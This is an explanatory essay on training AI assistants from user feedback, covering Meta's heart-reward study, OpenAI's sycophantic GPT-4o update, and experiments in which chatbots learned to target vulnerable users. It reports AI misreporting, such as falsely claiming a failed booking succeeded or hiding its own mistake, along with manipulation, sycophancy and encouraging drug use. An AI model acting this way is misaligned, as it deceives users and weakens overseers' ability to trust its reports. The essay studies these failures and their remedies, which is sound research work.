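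Errors in the scores do more harm when they follow a pattern. If a user clicks thumbs up by accident, nothing in the reply caused the click, so the assistant has nothing to learn from it. But the bargain pitch scores three points higher because it leaves out the wait, which the assistant can learn to do every time.

Repeated training can also make a rare fault common. Suppose 1 reply in 100 uses the bargain pitch and always beats the others. In each round, the assistant writes four replies to every request and learns to reproduce the winners exactly. Then:

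New share of bargain pitches = 1 − (1 − old share)⁴

The share of bad replies rises from 1 percent to 4, 15, 47 and then 92 percent over four rounds. Real training copies less perfectly and takes longer, but a developer who found one bad reply in 100 before training could still be wrong to ignore it.

### Hearts at Meta

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when Meta trained a chatbot partly on its users' reactions. Meta AI users can press and hold a message to give it a heart. Only about 0.1 percent of messages receive one.

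The researchers first looked for a signal that was available in large numbers, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction. To check the last of these, they used *retention*, meaning whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after they first tried the chatbot. A ten-point increase in the percentage of hearts on a user's first day was associated with 8 percent higher odds of staying, compared with 5 percent for thumbs-ups. If half of users would otherwise stay, 8 percent higher odds means that about 52 percent would. The link is modest and may exist only because people who already like the chatbot both give hearts and come back. Retention is also a proxy, since people can keep returning to an AI that does them no good.

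Next, the researchers trained a reward model on a million messages to predict which ones would get a heart. They raised the share of messages with hearts to 10 percent so that the model would see enough of them. Given one message with a heart and one without, the model scored the one with a heart higher about 85 percent of the time. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because people seldom give a heart to a refusal. Filtering such cases out of the data hardly helped, so the researchers left them in and relied on a separate safety reward.

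To check the reward model against live results, the researchers had it score ten versions of the chatbot on their answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared these scores with how often real users gave each version a heart. The correlation was 0.95, which is excellent for monitoring, and Han and colleagues recommend using the score, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. But none of the ten versions had been trained to earn hearts, so the correlation could not show how well the score would predict hearts once a chatbot was trained to raise it.

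Finally, they trained three versions of a larger model. Each version wrote four responses to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in every version, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
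|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on difficult prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The reward model kept predicting hearts fairly well. Its average score rose by 18 percent at the lower weight and 33 percent at the higher one, both within the margins of error of the live results. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the small reward models came to overrate the answers. A more accurate predictor of hearts would not have fixed Meta's problem, because people give hearts for warmth and pleasant endings as well as for useful answers.

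Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 percent and 16 percent. Those percentages mean little, because the score comes from a Bradley-Terry model and has no natural zero. Under the model's formula, the gap of 0.25 between the first and last versions means that annotators would prefer the first version's answer to the last version's about 56 percent of the time, a noticeable but not severe loss. The true loss may be larger, since the developers had also trained all three versions to score well on helpfulness.

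The most obvious fault was that the version with the highest weight began to overuse affectionate sign-offs such as "bye, sending love!" Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. When one user typed gibberish several times, this version said goodbye every time. The researchers did not see this repetition at the lower weight, but both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

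The goodbyes can explain only a little of the rise in hearts. If a goodbye doubles a message's chance of getting a heart, raising the share of messages with goodbyes from 0.72 to 2.8 percent adds only about 2 percent to the total number of hearts. Most of the 28 percent rise must have come from something else, probably the more cheerful tone that the researchers also noticed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Hearts are so rare that a 28 percent rise amounts to one extra heart in about 3,600 messages, but the training changed how the chatbot talked to everyone, including the great majority who never react.

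### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week when it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory of its users, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The ratings were often informative, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

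An invented example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can cause a problem together. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main training signal, but the flattering reply scores 3 points higher on users' thumbs ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs ratings are added with a weight of 0.2, the honest reply wins by 0.8 to 0.6. If the assistant also gains a memory that helps it flatter users better, and the flattering reply's lead in thumbs ratings grows to 5 points, the flattering reply wins by 1.0 to 0.8. Adding only the thumbs ratings or only the memory would have been harmless, so testing each change separately would have missed the problem.

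OpenAI tested the combined model before release, and its standard evaluations looked as favourable as the user trial. But none of the evaluations used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The expert testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy either. Some were more worried about the change in tone and style, but OpenAI released the update anyway.

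The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly a problem. Its replies flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give testers' impressions more weight, and in some cases have volunteers try a model before its launch. It also said it would block a release over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even if those problems were hard to measure and trial users liked the model.

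Later documents show that much of this machinery now exists. For an October 2025 update to GPT-5, OpenAI created tests for unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists sycophancy among the behaviours that OpenAI assesses separately. It also restates the company's commitment to optimise responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, and a new set of tests measures how closely they follow it. OpenAI reports compliance of 72 percent for GPT-4o and 87 percent for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These figures cover the whole document, so they don't show how much of the improvement comes from reduced sycophancy.

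OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a model must pass before the company's staff can use it widely. OpenAI introduced them because the model could hack and act on its own, so they are weak evidence that the company would hold back a model that was merely too agreeable.

The rules have also become more explicit. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that criticises any model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and warns against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants. Under this rule, Ana's assistant should tell her about the shorter layover and let her choose. But the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy in April 2025, and that month's model update was sycophantic anyway.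 A written rule has little effect if training rewards breaking it more than following it.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Flattery is easy to detect when a model flatters everyone. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could learn to reserve its worst behaviour for users who were susceptible to it. They trained Llama 3 8B, a small language model, over several rounds on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. Llama's behaviour was almost entirely good at the start.

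One of their settings closely resembles Ana's. A user asks the assistant to book a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users tended to react badly when the assistant admitted the error, so it learned three ways to avoid doing so:

- It claimed that the booking had succeeded.
- It cast doubt on the trip, for instance by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.
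- It carried on as if it had never tried to book, and asked for more details.

A lie of the first kind would earn a 5 from Ana until she reached the airport.

In another setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by things such as drugs or theft. Only some users would reward the chatbot for encouraging them. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2 percent of users would reward encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else appropriate advice. It could do this even if the notes did not include "gullible" or similar words, because it could use other differences to tell the groups apart.

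Averages hide this kind of harm. If 2 users in 100 get no benefit instead of 7 points, the average benefit falls only from 7 to 6.86, and the average rating may rise because those two users are pleased. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxic language also often showed little change, even in models trained entirely on users who could be manipulated, and they showed no difference when such users made up 2 percent of the total.

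The experiment can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for bad advice, because the researchers decided how the simulated users would react. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. They claim only that if a few users give such feedback, a chatbot can learn in training to find them. The booking result requires even weaker assumptions about users, because no user, however sensible, can see a hidden error. The same pattern appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which was more than three times the size of the Llama model.

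### How well the remedies work

The simplest remedy is to give the satisfaction score less weight. In Meta's results, the chatbot did not repeat its goodbyes at a weight of 0.1, but "bye" still became nearly three times as common, and safety violations rose about as much as at 0.3. A safe weight may also become unsafe when something else changes, as in the example of the assistant with a better memory.

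Adding other signals helps when their errors differ. Flattery may raise a user's rating of legal advice, but it shouldn't raise a lawyer's grade for it. The result also depends on how the developer combines the signals. Suppose an honest reply scores 7 for helpfulness and 5 for hearts, while a charming one scores 5 and 10. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the charming reply scores higher, 6.5 to 6.4, because its hearts make up for its lower helpfulness. If the developer requires a helpfulness score of at least 6 before counting hearts, the honest reply ranks first. Han and colleagues suggested such a rule but did not test it.

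The closest test of a minimum standard is a filter that Williams and colleagues tried. They had a second AI judge each conversation and removed those it considered harmful from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant learned to talk users out of their trips instead. A minimum standard therefore protects users only from faults the judge can recognise, and training will favour whatever the judge misses.

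Mixing in examples of safe behaviour helped even less. The therapy chatbot kept encouraging vulnerable users even when these examples made up as much as three quarters of the training data. But its results on the standard tests improved, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem.

A different weakness is that a developer with good ratings has a strong reason to go ahead with a release. Separate tests that can block the release address this. OpenAI's experience shows that the tests have to cover the fault in question and that someone has to be willing to act on the results. As some evidence of such willingness, the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, chair of OpenAI's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models. Neither request is known to have involved sycophancy.

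Blocking tests can also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a flattering model has a 5 percent chance of passing a test by luck. If a developer trains 20 such models and releases any that pass, the chance that at least one passes is 64 percent. The developer has then selected for error in the test, just as training selects for error in the ratings. It is safer to write new test questions for each release and keep them from the people who train the model.

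The remaining remedy is to use raters other than the user. Paid raters can check the record of what the assistant did, so they would see the failed booking. They are also harder to manipulate individually. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, whereas a user's messages reveal a lot about the user. Raters still share weaknesses, and earlier research found that training on their feedback can teach models to convince them of wrong answers.

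Han and colleagues turned to users because annotators who follow a company's guidelines may not want what users want. That is a fair objection to relying on annotators when the question is whether Ana would pay 160 dollars for a shorter wait, but not when it is whether she has a ticket. A developer can therefore leave matters of taste to the user, but check facts against records or with experts. Hindsight training helps in a similar way, because nobody gives a rating until the consequences are known.

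For an assistant like Ana's, this division seems the best place to start, because it removes the reward for hiding a failure, so nothing else has to outweigh that reward. It would still be worthwhile to give ratings a small weight and to use a release test, since no record can reveal every kind of flattery.

### Signs of trouble

Training can go wrong between releases, so the developer should make several comparisons after each round.

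| What to compare | Worrying result |
|---|---|
| Users' ratings and independent grades of the same conversations | Ratings rise while grades stall or fall |
| Failed bookings in the records and failures that the assistant admits | Failures stay at 5 percent while admissions fall to 1 percent |
| The assistant's habits before and after training | A stock phrase spreads, or the assistant asks fewer questions |
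| Changes in ratings by topic | Nearly all the improvement comes from emotional conversations |
| Replies to two test users who differ only in how trusting they seem | The trusting user gets worse advice |

Comparing topics matters because a low overall rate of flattery can hide high rates on some of them. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 finding by Anthropic that Claude was sycophantic in 25 percent of conversations about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality, both exceptions to the general pattern. People are also unlikely to check advice on these subjects against a record.

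The test with two users needs requests like those in the training data, because the learned behavior may appear only in response to familiar cues. Outside evaluators seldom have that data, so the developer has to run the test or give them access to the data. Asking the model to explain its behavior is a poor substitute. When Williams and colleagues let their therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good.

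Some warnings will not be quantitative. GPT-4o's testers, for example, could say only that the model felt slightly off. A developer who hears this while ratings are rising should delay the release until someone has read enough conversations to find out why the model feels that way.

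## How far satisfaction can serve as the standard of an AI's success

A user could be satisfied with something an AI should not have done, even if a high satisfaction score always meant that the user knew the relevant facts, had thought them over and approved of the result. Suppose a hotel refuses Ana a 90-dollar refund, and she has her assistant post 40 invented reviews about bedbugs there. The reviews are convincing, the hotel loses bookings, and a month later Ana is still delighted. Her score is accurate, but it leaves out the harm to the hotel's owner and to the travellers who believed the reviews.

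### The preference-based view

If an assistant's only job is to satisfy its user, this one did well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that much AI research relies on assumptions of this kind, which they call *preferentist*. They identify four theses:

- People behave roughly as if they were maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, and a single numerical function can represent those preferences.
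- Rational agents maximise *expected utility*, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, and developers should design or analyse AI systems by that standard.
- An AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences as fully as possible.
- An AI that serves several people should do the same for their combined preferences.

Few researchers would accept all of these theses, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think most approaches to alignment, including RLHF, assume at least two of them.

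Some preferences can't be represented by a single function, even when the person who holds them has made no mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone who can stay in a democratic country and risk severe poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option and still not think them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a *preferential gap* and attribute it to *incommensurable* values, which have no common scale.

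A small improvement can distinguish a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. If staying and leaving were equally good, an extra 100 dollars a year abroad would make leaving better. But someone torn between freedom and security is unlikely to make up their mind over 100 dollars. They prefer leaving with the extra money to leaving without it, yet have no preference between staying and either version of leaving. We can't represent this by giving each option one number, because staying would need the same number as both versions of leaving, and those two need different numbers.

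Giving each option two numbers solves the problem:

| | Freedom | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 9 | 2 |
| Leave | 1 | 8 |
| Leave with an extra 100 dollars a year | 1 | 8.1 |

Suppose one option beats another only if it scores at least as high on both values and higher on one. Then leaving with the extra money beats leaving without it, but neither beats staying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representing preferences this way, and cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences.

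The drawback is that an AI using two scales will often find no best option. That is the right result for emigration, where the person should make the choice, but it would be a nuisance for 200 flights, where Ana can easily weigh 160 dollars against seven hours. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. Their objection therefore applies only weakly to a satisfaction score for bookings, but strongly to one for advice about how to live.

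A preference also leaves out the reasons behind it. Ana may want a short layover because she has a meeting the next morning, and she might happily accept a longer one on the way home if the flight is cheaper. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling decisions in three stages. People *evaluate* the options by each value they care about, *commensurate* those values by weighing them against one another where they can, and then *decide*. An assistant that knew only Ana's final choice would probably book another short layover for the trip home, while one that knew how she had evaluated the options could predict that she would choose differently.

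Expected utility theory only requires a person's preferences to be consistent with each other. Ana's wish to ruin the hotel is consistent with her other preferences, so the theory gives no reason to object to it.

### Standards for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would judge an AI by standards that suit its social role. A system with a narrow task would have to meet the criteria for that task, and a general-purpose assistant would have to live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Ana's assistant might have to tell her about the main alternatives before it buys anything, spend only what she has authorised, and refuse to lie to hotels or other travellers on her behalf. It would still follow her wishes in most of its work, as a good travel agent does with a client.

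All groups with a stake in the system would have to negotiate these standards. Hotel owners and travellers may never agree on what makes a good holiday, but both have reason to oppose fake reviews, which could harm any hotel and mislead any traveller. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer such agreements to adding up everyone's preferences, partly because the sum is too hard to maximise and people can gain by misreporting what they want. They envisage many AI systems with different standards rather than a single system serving the preferences of all humanity.

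This explains what went wrong with the reviews better than Ana's score does, but roles are not a complete answer. Debt collectors have professional standards too, and these could be harsh if debtors had no say in them. Somebody also has to decide who counts as affected and what happens when those people can't agree. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cover many topics and say they aren't offering a decisive argument for any one thesis.

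### The case for preferences

Russell's broad definition of preferences answers several of these objections. If preferences concern whole futures, Ana can prefer a future in which she keeps her promises, treats hotels fairly and hears the truth. Her wish to keep a promise is easier to express with a reward function that scores entire histories than with one that adds up a score for each moment, because the value of what she does today depends on what she said last month.

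Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this but point out that it makes preferences much harder to learn. Many functions already fit any set of purchases, and scoring whole histories allows even stranger ones. For instance, someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges might value that exact sequence and nothing else. The researchers concede that every way of representing preferences must balance expressiveness against ease of learning and computing, so their own alternatives have the same difficulty. Russell's definition is therefore more useful for describing what an AI should aim at than for calculating whether it succeeded.

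They also suggest assuming that people use their limited time and attention sensibly, which would justify giving more weight to Ana's slower choices. A defender of preferences can accept this idea without accepting the rest of the critique.

The moral case for preferences is that people should run their own lives. They sometimes choose badly, but anyone who overrules them usually knows less about their lives and may have interests of their own. In March 2026 OpenAI used this argument to explain why it did not want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative. If its models obeyed only the instructions that fitted the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". In one of its examples, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, and OpenAI says the model should write the plan without making the user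 justify the business first.

The example also shows a drawback of this policy, which is that the company's future customers have no say in the conversation. But if the developer of a widely used AI refused to help any lawful business it disapproved of, it would gain great power over which businesses exist. It is reasonable to leave most of these decisions to the law, at least where the law works.

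Critics of using preferences as the standard also disagree about what should replace them. Role-based standards, richer descriptions of people's values, and measures of well-being could each lead to a different judgment of the same conversation, and a developer would have to justify its choice to users who only wanted their instructions followed.

### Four difficult cases

**A satisfied user whose request harms others.** A defender of preferences can condemn the fake reviews by counting the preferences of the hotel's owner and the misled travellers as well as Ana's. But adding up everyone's preferences can also favour a harmful request. Suppose 1,000 people each gain one point from a video that humiliates a stranger, and the stranger loses 100. Posting the video then produces a net gain of 900 points. We could give large losses extra weight or refuse to count enjoyment of someone's humiliation,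 but we would have to justify doing so by something other than the preferences themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that Russell also recognises antisocial preferences as a problem.

A role standard can prohibit an assistant from helping to humiliate people, however many others would enjoy it. But it still has to distinguish this kind of harm from acceptable ones. If Ana takes the last seat on a flight, another traveller loses out, but few people would say her assistant should have refused to book it.

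Suppose the assistant forgets to file Ana's insurance claim and tells her that the insurer rejected it. She is satisfied and thanks it for trying. On Russell's view, the assistant failed Ana, because she wanted the money and almost certainly wanted the truth. That is the right verdict, so the case is an objection to using her gratitude as the standard, but not to using her preferences.

A user who would prefer a comforting lie is a harder case for the preference view. If an assistant lies whenever it predicts that the user would be grateful, even people who want the truth can't rely on its reassurances, because they can't tell whether it has taken them for someone who would prefer a lie. This is a reason for a standard of honesty that doesn't vary with each user's wishes. The assistant can still agree not to bring up a painful subject, since that doesn't require lying.

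Correct medical advice can leave a user unsatisfied. Ana has chest pain at midnight, and the assistant tells her to go to an emergency department. Suppose that 5 in 100 people with her symptoms have a dangerous condition. The other 95 spend a miserable night in a waiting room and don't need treatment. If they rate the advice 2 out of 5 and the five who needed treatment rate it 5, the average is 2.15. Suppose another assistant tells everyone to wait until morning. The 95 sleep well and rate the advice 5, so the average is 5 if the others are too ill to answer or have died.

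Waiting for the consequences doesn't correct this error, because the worse advice gets the better hindsight ratings. A doctor who reads the conversation and knows the risks is a much better judge of whether the advice was correct. Ana's low rating is still useful because it may show that the assistant frightened her unnecessarily or didn't explain its reasons. If she understands the danger and decides to stay at home, the assistant should not trick her into going. The ordinary standards of medicine already require both sound advice and respect for an informed refusal, which is a good argument for borrowing standards from existing roles.

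People can be content with very little for different reasons. Rosa earns two thirds of the legal minimum wage and asks an assistant to help her make it last. She is pleased with the budget it draws up, but she may have adapted to having little, or may never have heard of the minimum wage. Tomas knows what he gave up when he left a well-paid job to live in a monastery, and he is just as pleased with a budget of the same size. Their ratings are identical, but Rosa would probably want more if she knew that the law entitled her to it.

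The assistant should tell Rosa about the minimum wage and let her decide what to do, because she might have good reasons for not confronting her employer. Urging Tomas to earn more would impose someone else's idea of a good life on him. Preferences work fairly well as a standard in these two cases, once we ask what each person knows and could realistically choose. Negotiated standards could do worse, because people who have learned to expect little may also agree to little.

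### Richer accounts of what people value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes recording more about people's values than their preferences reveal. Tan Zhi-Xuan is one of its lead contributors, so the paper develops the earlier critique and is not independent support for it. Its proposed *thick models of value* would separate values such as love and responsibility from passing tastes, fads and addictions, and would store the reasons that connect one value to another.

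Suppose a user asks for help with their health. An assistant that tracks only preferences might try to add the most years to the user's life. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, the assistant works out that the user means "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life. It could then recommend dancing over a strict diet that the user would hate. Knowing the user's reasons also helps when circumstances change. If someone values health so they can be present for their children, a training plan that takes up every weekend defeats that purpose, even if they are proud of the results.

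Edelman and colleagues criticise attempts to repair preferences by counting only informed ones or by leaving out choices made under addiction. They are right that these repairs depend on a prior judgement about what counts as enough information or as an addiction, which preferences can't supply. But thick models need the same judgement, because someone has to decide whether an evening of video games expresses a love of play or a compulsion. Edelman and colleagues rely partly on what most people would recognise as a legitimate value, which could put people with unusual commitments at a disadvantage. They also describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

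Their point about institutions is easier to act on. A user may want meaningful connection, but the recommendation system measures "engagement", the company reports daily active users, and its investors look at quarterly revenue. A better description of the user's values won't help much if the company still rewards its staff for revenue. In Ana's case, a reviewer should ask whether the travel company earns more when the assistant sells her the first flight it finds.

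In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) diagnose a problem more than they propose a replacement. They started from four influential papers, collected 576 others that cited them, and closely read 94 that dealt with value alignment. Most of the 94 did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. The researchers decided to check for a definition only after an initial reading showed how few papers had one.

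The sample probably exaggerates the field's reliance on preferences. Three of the four starting papers are about learning from human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them are likely to use the same methods. The sample also stops in 2024. But these limits don't excuse papers on aligning AI with human values that don't define values. Smart and colleagues' checklist is also useful to developers. It includes whether a project treats value as one thing or many, whether it assumes that values are measurable, and whether anyone consulted actual people. The last question is becoming more important as developers replace human raters with language models.

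*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) makes the most practical proposal, that every provider of language models should offer at least one mode optimised and tested for long-term well-being. Users would choose whether to turn it on. The mode's designers would have to decide over what period to measure well-being, whose interests to include and what role the assistant should play. The paper's conference abstract suggests three roles (concierge, collaborator and coach) and says that the model should explain openly why it is pushing back. A user who picks the coach has agreed to hear unwelcome things, much as people do when they hire a human coach.

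The abstract proposes measuring lasting progress towards people's goals and reduced regret. Both would improve on approval at the end of a conversation, but neither is safe to rely on alone. People don't regret errors they haven't discovered, and Rosa could meet every goal she sets while her employer keeps underpaying her. A provider would need to combine these measures with checks on facts and on harm to others.

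Letting users opt in is a good reply to the charge of *paternalism*, interfering with people's choices for their own good. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes *consented guidance*, where users authorise a system to help them act on their longer-term goals, from *technocratic imposition*, where someone else picks the goals. It also accepts that some users will want an AI that just follows instructions. But the people who most need a guidance mode may never turn it on. A student who enjoys having an AI write every essay has little reason to switch to a coach. Consent covers only the person who gives it, so Ana's choice of mode can't authorise harm to her sister or to a hotel.

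### User intent in OpenAI's Model Spec

In the Model Spec it published in October 2026, OpenAI tries to combine deference to users with standards they haven't chosen. Its five values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI describes it as "understanding and helping people pursue what matters to them". This is broader than obeying instructions or pleasing people. OpenAI's reason is that its models increasingly face situations their instructions don't address.

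A model that tries to infer what a user wants beyond the literal instruction may infer something the user never meant. OpenAI addresses this by letting the model use its predictions to inform people but not to decide for them. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, a user wants to send an angry email that they might later regret. The model can raise that possibility and help the user think, but it should not act as if the user has already made the decision it predicts.

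An assistant that simply maximised its estimate of Ana's preferences might buy the 780-dollar ticket once it was confident enough. Asking her first takes a few seconds of her time and protects her if the estimate is wrong. Asking every time about small matters, such as an aisle or window seat, would be tiresome, so she could tell the assistant to make those choices for her.

The new Spec also limits what a model may infer from signs of approval. OpenAI has retired most of its detailed rules on style, so that style can adapt to what people prefer. But the model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective, even if they seem likely to enjoy one. The assistant can give Ana shorter answers if her reactions show that she likes them, but it should not start taking her side because she likes to hear that her sister is wrong. The same limit makes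 sense for a satisfaction score, because users know which style they like but often can't tell whether an answer is biased.

Harm minimisation and care give other people some protection, because they require the model to consider the foreseeable consequences of its actions and everyone affected. The strictest limits cover only extreme cases. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) had already ruled out any use of its models for severe harms such as acts of violence, and Mowshowitz reports that these red lines haven't changed. Fake hotel reviews are far less serious than these harms, so the decision on Ana's request depends on less absolute rules and on the model's judgement.

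Mowshowitz finds two weaknesses that matter for such cases. First, OpenAI lowered the authority of its principle on controlling side effects, so users can now explicitly override it, although this may change little in practice. Second, many of the new examples have obvious answers. The five values often conflict, and easy examples don't show what a model should do when being faithful to a user would moderately harm someone else. They would also give little help to a reviewer judging such a conversation.

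Edelman and colleagues object to documents that describe values in ordinary text without any theory of what values are, and cite an earlier Model Spec as an example. They expect vague principles to fail in new situations and to need constant patching. OpenAI replies in effect that people can inspect and dispute a written rule, and that intelligence alone doesn't determine how a model should trade one value against another. Constant patching is a drawback, but a public rule that needs correcting is easier to hold a company to than a model of values that few outsiders could read.

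The Spec comes close to the written standard for a role that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want, but it lacks the agreement they call for. OpenAI's staff both propose and approve the changes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the company has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it has struck, but hotel owners can only comment, and OpenAI can ignore them. OpenAI also admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, so a reviewer has to check what a model did rather than assume it followed the rules.

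### A guide for reviewers

A user's satisfaction should decide whether an AI succeeded if the user is informed and has realistic alternatives, the question is about taste or how to run their own life, and the AI has not wronged anyone else. If the user lacks facts or alternatives, their satisfaction is only evidence of success. A reviewer should set it aside when judging whether the AI told the truth, gave sound expert advice or treated other people acceptably.

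| Case | What the user's satisfaction can do | What else to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ana chooses between two flights after seeing both | Settle success | Whether the assistant left out any important option |
| Tomas is pleased with a small budget for a simple life | Settle success | Whether he knows his alternatives and could still take them |
| A user is content after advice on whether to emigrate | Provide evidence | Whether the AI explained what each choice would cost without pushing the user towards one |
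| Rosa is pleased with a budget but doesn't know the minimum wage | Provide evidence | What she thinks after she learns what the law entitles her to |
| Ana resents being told to go to hospital | Provide evidence about the explanation, but none about whether the advice was correct | A doctor's assessment of what the assistant knew and said |
| Ana thanks an assistant that hid its own mistake | Nothing: set it aside | The record of what the assistant did |
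| Ana is delighted with 40 fake reviews | Nothing: set it aside | The harm to others and the standards for the assistant's role |
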